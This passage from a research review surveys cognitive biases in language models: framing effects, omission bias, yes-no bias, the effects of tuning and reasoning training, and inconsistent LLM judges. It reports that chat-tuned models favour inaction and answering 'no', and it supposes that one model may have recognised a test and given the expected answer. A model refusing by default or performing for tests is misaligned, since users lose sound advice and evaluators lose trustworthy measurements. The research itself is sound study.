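People and both models gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the order shifted ratings by about 1.3 points in people, 1.5 in GPT-4o and 0.4 in GPT-5.2. The effect in GPT-4o was therefore roughly as large as in people, and the effect in GPT-5.2 was about a third as large. These averages don't adjust for small differences in how often each case came up, but the statistical tests do, and they also showed a much weaker order effect in GPT-5.2.

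Giving an intermediate rating strengthened the effect of the last passage people read. Their final ratings fell by 0.54 points when the innocence passage came last and rose by 0.39 when the guilt passage did. In GPT-4o, the intermediate rating raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. Bessis and colleagues treat this as a separate bias specific to GPT-4o, in which rating inflates later judgments of guilt. GPT-5.2's final rating barely changed when the innocence passage came last and rose by 0.33 when the guilt passage did, which is somewhat closer to the human pattern. The newer model therefore resembles people less than GPT-4o does in the size of the order effect, but more in how it responds to the intermediate rating.

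Tversky and Kahneman's students showed the gain-loss framing effect without anyone naming it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had almost no framing gap until the prompt named the effect, because it chose the safe option nearly every time under both wordings. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the safe option in 99.4% of gain-worded runs and 37.5% of loss-worded ones, a gap of 62 points. The gap was 79 points in an invented, non-medical scenario, so the model was not just repeating the famous result. It may have applied general information about framing effects, or it may have identified the prompt as a test and given the expected answer.

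### Moral dilemmas and the preference for inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked whether models share omission bias, the human tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. In their first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The researchers prompted the models either to emulate a person's decision or to give advice. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, and divides the dilemmas into 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems.

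The moral dilemmas set the option with the best overall consequences against a moral rule. They included whether to allow a medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. Models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a rule, so respect for rules alone would not explain the preference.

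The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, as when someone decides whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people on these problems, but according to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, only when the altruistic option required no action. People chose that option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others.

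The second study, with 474 people, separated a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same physical action could be the "yes" answer or the "no" answer. The preference for inaction appeared again, but most models also leaned towards "no", so their decision could change with the wording. For example, someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem might ask whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping. A model that answers "no" to both gives contradictory advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists 490 participants, and in that version GPT-4o was the exception to the lean towards "no".

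The third study repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports an average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. The models were therefore about two to seven times as sensitive as people to this change of wording.

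To find the source of the biases, the final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version Meta had fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly and that the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. If the model had picked up its preference for inaction from human writing, the pretrained version should have shown it too. A model can therefore be biased in the same direction as people without having copied the bias from them, although this evidence comes from a single model family.

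The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a broader result that is consistent with this one. Researchers assembled data on about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments and found that pretrained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families predicted people's behavior better than their further-trained versions.

### Later tests of inaction and "no"

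The preference for inaction varies widely between models. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill it only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell him. In the second, the friend will kill it unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

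Those rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected contested scenarios. Across the eight models, the average rate was about 30% for the selected scenarios and 17% for a random sample of all the valid ones. The rates are also confounded because "no" meant inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favored the word would get the same score as one that favored doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues' second study avoided this problem.

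The lean towards "no" can itself have several causes. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about twenty moral dilemmas, some of them taken from Cheung and colleagues, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, printing "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others. For each printed order, the bias is

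d = (share endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it) − (share endorsing it when "no" does)

A consistent model has a d of 0, and one that always answers "no" has a d of −1. The average of d over the two printed orders measures the bias due to the word itself. Half the difference (d with "yes" first minus d with "no" first) measures the bias due to its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" printed first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. The same arithmetic gives −0.49 with "no" printed first, so swapping the order of the two words removed almost half of the apparent bias.

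Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, to test whether models favored affirming whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the yes/no format, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. An aversion to the word "yes" could have hidden this bias in the yes/no format. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards the word "yes", and Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of any kind. The tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2024 models is therefore not a general trait of language models.

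### Errors unlike human ones

These differences support an older doubt about whether the models' mistakes should be called human biases. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models reasoning tasks from cognitive psychology. Many of the wrong answers came from illogical reasoning or sensitivity to the prompt, and didn't match the systematic errors that people make. Some models also alternated between right and wrong answers when given the same problem again. People and models could therefore make quite different errors even if their error rates were similar.

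*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows how such instability can look like a set of values. Oh and Demberg repeated a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that had given models the Moral Machine scenarios, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whose lives to spare. Takemoto had reported that models broadly shared human priorities, such as sparing people over pets. Using 50,000 scenarios, Oh and Demberg reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly. When they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

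With the new labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Takemoto's method had also distributed the characters' attributes unevenly between the two options, so a model that always picked the same option could seem to favor younger characters. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models turned out to be choosing more or less at random on several attributes.

Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and not every later model shares its failure. The newer models Huang tested gave consistent moral ratings across different scales and wordings. When they stated a decision in their own words, two other models classified the replies and agreed on the decision 99.3% of the time. The median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87. These models appear to have fairly stable moral positions that a forced choice can distort. A comparison with people should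 therefore establish that a model gives the same answer under different labels and formats before treating that answer as the model's position.

### Whether models should share human biases

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question the assumption in most research on these effects that a less biased model is better. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that a bias can be an adaptation to circumstances. As in McKenzie and Sher's argument, the wording may be informative. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the alternatives are worse.

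Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and can swerve into one other person instead. A car biased towards inaction will hit the three. Correcting that bias means deciding that the car should hit the one, a moral choice on which people disagree. They extend the point to biases found only in models, including the yes-no bias. They see two ways forward, which are to remove all cognitive biases in the name of logic or to keep those that work well in practice. The second requires someone to decide what working well means for users of different ages, cultures and circumstances.

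The argument about neutrality is sound for the car but weaker for contradictory answers. In the deer scenario, Lee and colleagues count a model as unbiased whether it consistently favors killing the animal or consistently favors leaving it alive, so asking for consistency leaves the moral question open. Training will still push a model towards one answer, so developers can't avoid the choice entirely. But saying "no" to both versions is not a wiser compromise, because the model's advice then depends on which version the user asked.

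Lior and colleagues ask whether developers should preserve human responses such as the framing effect or reduce them for the sake of fairness and consistency. The answer depends on how the model is used. A researcher who simulates survey participants needs a model whose answers shift with the wording as much as people's do, and under the same conditions, while an examiner who uses a model to grade essays wants no shift at all. The yes-no bias is unhelpful for both uses because it makes a model less consistent and less like a person.

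## Whether size, fine-tuning or reasoning training removes the effects

Early tests suggested that human-like errors would disappear as language models improved. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested models on 150 puzzles and 50 trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. A late version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, answered 10.5% of the 200 items correctly, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and 97% for GPT-4.

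These errors became more common as models grew, then disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Early models such as GPT-2 mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. The tempting answer made up 56% of replies from BLOOM, 63% from LLaMA and an average of 84.5% from the text-davinci versions of GPT-3. OpenAI has not published enough about ChatGPT and GPT-4 to show what changed, but Hagendorff and Fabi think training in step-by-step reasoning is the most likely cause. When they put 45 solved examples before each question, text-davinci-003 answered 77.5% correctly.

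None of these items tested framing or anchoring. A model could solve every puzzle and still prefer the gamble whenever the options describe deaths.

### Size

Both large framing tests included the same four Llama models, which range in size from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). On Knipper and colleagues' items, the share of biased answers fell steadily as size increased, but this may just be because the larger models were better at the arithmetic that some items require. On Malberg and colleagues' test, the framing score rose with size up to 8 billion parameters, then fell slightly at 70 billion.

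A large model can also be very sensitive to gain-loss framing. Qwen3 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, had the second-largest framing gap of the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested without information cards.

More capable LLM judges contradict themselves less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. But according to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), even Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases. Anchoring shows no sign of a steady trend with size. Among the 20 models Malberg and colleagues tested, a small one, WizardLM-2 7B, had the lowest anchoring score.

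### Instruction tuning and pretraining

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on three biases. They did not test gain-loss framing or anchoring. The closest of the three is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with a higher average payoff. One of their questions offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. A second version makes both chances four times as high, so that the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble pays more on average in both versions ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000), but people often switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The score for this bias is

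bias score = (share choosing the $3,000 when it is certain) − (share choosing it when it is not)

The other two biases were belief bias and the decoy effect. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior product makes one of the other products more attractive.

| Model family | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias (invalid arguments) |
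|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned, then trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5 | Instruction-tuned (Flan-T5) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretrained | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Bias scores rose after tuning in every family, although the increase in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. GPT-4, which was almost perfect on Hagendorff and Fabi's puzzles, still scored 0.20 on the certainty effect and 0.38 on one of the two decoy measures. Size made no consistent difference. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 showed more bias than the 3-billion one on three of five measures and less on two. On one of those two, its score was lower because it did worse on the neutral questions used for comparison.

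A pretrained model can score near zero without having sound judgment. On the decoy questions, the pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues also gave the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, and its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. Mistral apparently had the bias already, but it didn't show until the model could follow the format. The other pretrained models stayed close to zero even with examples, so trouble with the format can't explain all of the increases.

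In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to trace such biases to their source. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the developers had published both the training data and the methods. They measured 32 biases, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues' test.

The researchers first fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data three times. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights, so differences between the three versions showed how much the scores varied by chance. They then swapped the data, training OLMo on T5's Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and T5 on OLMo's Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants.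 With three seeds for each of the four combinations of model and data, this produced 12 models. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save computing power.

Finally, they wrote each model's results as a list of 32 scores and checked which models had similar lists. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b):

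s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. Only the grouping by pretrained model beat at least 95 of 100 random reshufflings. When the researchers used bias scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, both groupings beat chance, but the pretrained model still mattered more.

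These groupings are weak, since two models with the same pretrained base were on average only 11% closer together than two with different bases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so a difference between them may not come from their training text. A check on six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B partly addresses this problem, because those two bases are the same size and the models again grouped by base more than by instruction data.

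The scores for framing and anchoring, on the scale from Malberg and colleagues' test, show how much the random seed matters.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Framing score, by seed | Anchoring score, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 |
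| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 |

With either dataset, the framing score averaged about 0.5 for OLMo and 0.12 for T5, which supports the conclusion that pretraining matters more. However, the original Flan-T5, whose developers trained all of its weights on the full dataset, scored 0.44, and the original tuned OLMo scored 0.35. The large gap between the two base models may therefore come from the less compute-intensive training method.

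### Reconciling the accounts

Itzhak and colleagues attributed the biases to instruction tuning in 2023 and to pretraining in 2025, but the two findings can be reconciled. The 2023 study compared models before and after tuning, which shows how much bias appears with tuning. The 2025 study compared tuned models with one another, which shows why their biases differ. Tuning may bring out tendencies acquired in pretraining, as the Mistral result suggests. But it doesn't always make a model more human-like. Tuning took OLMo's certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and its score for belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, both in the opposite direction to people.

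This account fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that the chat version of Llama 3.1 favored inaction and the answer "no", while the pretrained version did not. It is harder to reconcile with their result for Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychology experiments, which showed neither bias. The content of the fine-tuning data must therefore matter in some cases. Flan and Tulu-2 both teach a model to follow instructions, so swapping one for the other may have been too small a change to reveal this.

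The 2025 experiment also left out training on human preferences, which usually follows instruction tuning in commercial chatbots. The evidence on that stage is mixed. GPT-3's certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67 in the version with human feedback. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues that covered nine models and 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In that study, such training made models less sensitive to the wording changes that bias people and more sensitive to other changes. A researcher could settle this by giving several pretrained models the same chat training and measuring the biases after each stage.

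### Reasoning training

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide the strongest evidence that training can make choices more consistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
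| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared once with the amounts as winnings and once with them as losses. The prompts either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions 10 times. Seven of the models were leading commercial ones, seven were open models that anyone can download, and six were versions of the open OLMo 3 models saved partway through training.

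The researchers compared the models with the human participants and with an imaginary decision-maker they call *economicus*, which always chooses the higher average payoff. The leading models formed two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within the same group and typically about 0.6 or lower across groups.

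Neither group behaved much like people. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. The participants' correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had chosen gambles on which people are known not to always pick the option with the highest average payoff.

To measure sensitivity to framing, Ge and colleagues calculated

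frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of answers choosing a given option, such as option A. By this measure, the reasoning models were insensitive to gain-loss framing and the conversational models were highly sensitive. People were more consistent than the conversational models.

The measure has a serious weakness. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so the two versions are not equivalent frames. A good decision-maker should therefore often reverse its choice between them. Any complete reversal scores well, including the one that prospect theory predicts. Choosing at random also gets a perfect score, as the second pair of gambles shows.

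| Decision-maker | Chooses A, gains | Chooses A, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Is cautious with gains and gambles with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Takes the certain amount both times | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Ge and colleagues pooled the 360 participants into one set of percentages, so disagreement between people could raise the human score. The claim that conversational models are more sensitive to framing than people is therefore weak. The result for reasoning models is stronger because it does not depend on the formula. A model's correlation with *economicus* can be close to 1 only if the model picks the higher average payoff in both the gain and the loss versions.

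Wording can affect a model without changing its choices, so an experiment that records only choices can miss the effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times in an edited version of a classic framing problem. But the probability it reported for the risky option was about 11 points lower under loss wording than under gain wording, the opposite of the shift seen in humans.

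### Evidence from paired models

Some open models come in conversational and reasoning versions, which gives a closer view of what training does. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, in which the chance of choosing option A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the subjective value of an option and β is decisiveness, which the researchers estimated separately for gains and losses. A model with β near 0 chooses almost at random, while one with β at 1,000, the highest value they allowed, almost always takes the option it values more. These are the estimates for gambles with stated probabilities.

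| Model | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more decisive in every pair, for both gains and losses. Both conversational Qwen models were fairly decisive about gains but close to random about losses. Ge and colleagues warn that these estimates can be unstable, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

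All the open models trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the reasoning group, and all the others fell into the conversational group. The effect of size was less clear. Larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones to both people and *economicus*, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking was closer to both than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model. Across the intermediate versions of OLMo 3, neither later training on preferred answers nor reinforcement learning showed a systematic effect. Ge and colleagues suggest that the two types of model diverge earlier, when developers fine-tune them on example answers.

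The OLMo models also give some reason to doubt that reasoning training has a lasting effect. The developers built Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, and it still behaved like a conversational model. Working through the problem before answering may matter more than having once learned to do so. The experiment can't show which matters more, because its prompts asked for a choice and an explanation but didn't require the model to calculate before choosing. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved conversational models further from *economicus* than asking for one sentence did.

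### Questions with and without a computable answer

Reasoning models respond to framing in other tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed average payoffs closely in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but it changed its recommendation with the wording in 32.6% of cases in the advice benchmark from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 did so in 33.4% of cases. In Payne's invented military crises, reasoning models were no steadier than the others.

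Reasoning may protect a model only when the model can calculate the answer. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, it can multiply each amount by its probability and compare the results. This kind of calculation can't settle whether a patient should accept a treatment with a 60% chance of success, because the answer also depends on how much the patient minds the side effects and how bad failure would be. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios don't fully specify these preferences. The model has to assume the rest, and the wording may influence what it assumes.

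When Payne removed the story from his scenarios and gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely mathematical version, the framing effect disappeared. Across the gain and loss versions, o3 rated the options equally good in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne required a choice, both models chose the certain option every time. GPT-4o is a conversational model, so here the type of question mattered more than reasoning training. But o3's calculations refer to a linear value function, which makes a decision-maker neutral about risk. If the problem supplied that function, Payne had also told the models how to value the outcomes.

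When models in Ge and colleagues' study had to estimate probabilities from a list of past payoffs, they moved away from *economicus*. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models and large for most of the open ones. A model can still calculate an average from a list, but doing so is harder, so the protection may depend on how easy the calculation is. However, this comparison measures how well the models followed average payoffs and doesn't measure framing separately.

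Other results suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete. Under ordinary prompts, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the safe option in the disease problem, as o3 did in Payne's mathematical version. A model can therefore also be consistent because it has a fixed way of breaking ties. Calculating the averages doesn't guarantee consistency either. In the military crises, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time and still took more risk in the loss versions. All of the options had the same average, so the calculation didn't favor any of them, and the situation changed along with the wording, as in Payne's championship game.

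The apparent conflict could also come from the answers the researchers allowed. Zhang and colleagues let the models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and almost all the changes involved "uncertain". Ge and colleagues' models had to pick one of two gambles. A slight change in a model's leaning could move it from "uncertain" to "no" in the advice test without affecting its choice between gambles.

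A direct test would use the same scenarios throughout and vary only whether the question has a computable answer. For example, an investor could ask about a fund with a 60% chance of gaining $10,000 and a 40% chance of losing $5,000. One version would say that the investor wants the highest average return, and the other would leave the goal out. Each would have equivalent gain and loss wordings, and the same model would answer many times with reasoning on and off. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning would nearly eliminate the effect of wording when the goal is stated, but not when it is missing. The researcher would also run the test with and without an "uncertain" option to rule out the answer format as the cause.

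A similar test would work for LLM judges. If the hypothesis is right, a reasoning model should grade arithmetic consistently, where it can check the answer, but remain sensitive to wording when it grades essays, where it must weigh a weak argument against good prose.

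## Language models as judges: how the question is worded

Developers use LLM judges to compare versions of a model, rank models on public leaderboards, check replies for harmful content and supply rewards in training. An engineer writing the judge's prompt makes several choices unrelated to the quality of the answers. The prompt may ask for a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two answers. It names the property to judge, such as truthfulness or coherence. It often includes a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains or what each score means, and sometimes a few sample verdicts.

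The criterion, the rubric and any sample verdicts in the prompt can each affect a judge's verdicts. The judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) graded dialogue replies fairly reliably for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but all of them fell well short of the usual standard of reliability when grading understandability. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap and expensive judges gave exam answers the same scores when they had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and the judges agreed less. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with human graders. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), sample verdicts that leaned towards acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above that of human graders, while samples that leaned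 equally far towards rejection had almost no effect.

### Asking whether a property is present or absent

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested whether asking about a property's opposite, instead of the property itself, changes a judge's verdict. They gave 14 judges four tasks and asked each judge two questions about every item. One task was jailbreak detection, or checking whether a prompt has tricked a model into helping with something its developer prohibits.

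| Task | Items | Positive question | Negative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide actionable, concrete guidance? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

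The judge had to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and then answer "yes" or "no". A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so Hwang and colleagues calculated

inconsistency rate = share of items with "yes" to both + share with "no" to both

acquiescence = share of "yes" answers across both questions − 50%

The second formula equals half the difference between the share of double "yes" answers and the share of double "no" answers. A judge that tosses a coin has an inconsistency rate of 50% and an acquiescence of zero. A judge that ignores the negation, or always gives the same answer, has an inconsistency rate of 100%.

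| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.0% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 47.7% | +0.21 |
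| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3% | 32.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 16.7% | −2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 8.2% | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.19 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.6% | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.57 |
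| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.77% | −1.38 |

No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average inconsistency rate, at 5.69%. Little of that was run-to-run variation, since its answers disagreed in only 0.8% of cases when Hwang and colleagues asked the same question three times. They didn't run this check on the other judges. One of the two verdicts in a contradictory pair must be wrong, so GPT-5's average rate of 5.77% means that at least 2.9% of its verdicts were wrong, averaged over the four tasks.

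The smallest models did about as badly as a coin toss or worse, while every judge with 32 billion parameters or more contradicted itself on an average of about 8% of items or less. The improvement with size was uneven. Qwen2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B version.

The Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the OpenAI models towards "no". The acquiescence scores look tiny because they average over thousands of consistent answers, but the leanings are strong among the contradictions alone. Combining the two measures and weighting by task size shows that GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions on about 3.7% of items and "yes" to both on about 1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were about 1.8% and 6.6%. The prompts always printed "yes" before "no", so the results can't separate a preference for the word from a preference for its position. Position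 mattered a good deal in Haonan Huang's moral dilemmas.

Averaged over all 14 judges, the inconsistency rate was about 25% for jailbreak detection and truthfulness, and about 17% for toxicity and grammar. Most of this inconsistency came from the small models. The four OpenAI judges averaged 10% for jailbreak detection, 7% for truthfulness, 6% for grammar and 4% for toxicity. Hwang and colleagues also found that judges leaned towards "yes" on the grammar and toxicity tasks and towards "no" on the other two.

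These models date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. The paper does not cover negated questions, so these newer judges' inconsistency rates on them are unknown.

### How 32 contradictory verdicts affect a pass rate

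In jailbreak detection, GPT-5 was inconsistent on 32 of the 300 items (10.67%). Whether it calls those responses safe or unsafe depends on which question the engineer chose.

If GPT-5 says "no" to both questions, the response passes when the prompt asks whether it provided dangerous guidance and fails when the prompt asks whether it avoided such guidance. If GPT-5 says "yes" to both, the reverse happens. The two pass rates therefore differ by

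(double "no" − double "yes") / all items

If the 32 contradictions split evenly between double "yes" and double "no" answers, they cancel out, but if they all go one way, the pass rate changes by 10.67 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues do not publish the split for this task. Across all four tasks, GPT-5 gave nearly four double "no" answers for every double "yes". The same ratio here would mean about 25 double "no" and 7 double "yes" answers, which would change the pass rate by (25 − 7) / 300 = 6 points.

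A change of this size can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose system A produces many borderline responses, with the split just described, and system B produces few.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to both questions | 240 | 256 |
| Unsafe according to both questions | 28 | 38 |
| "No" to both | 25 | 4 |
| "Yes" to both | 7 | 2 |
| Pass rate when asking "Did it provide guidance?" | 88.3% | 86.7% |
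| Pass rate when asking "Did it avoid guidance?" | 82.3% | 86.0% |

System A leads by 1.7 points with the first question and trails by 3.7 with the second. Grading both systems with the same prompt does not prevent this reversal, because the wording affects A's grades more than B's. With 300 items, each pass rate also has a sampling error of about ±4 points. Adding items would reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the wording.

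### Rewording without negation

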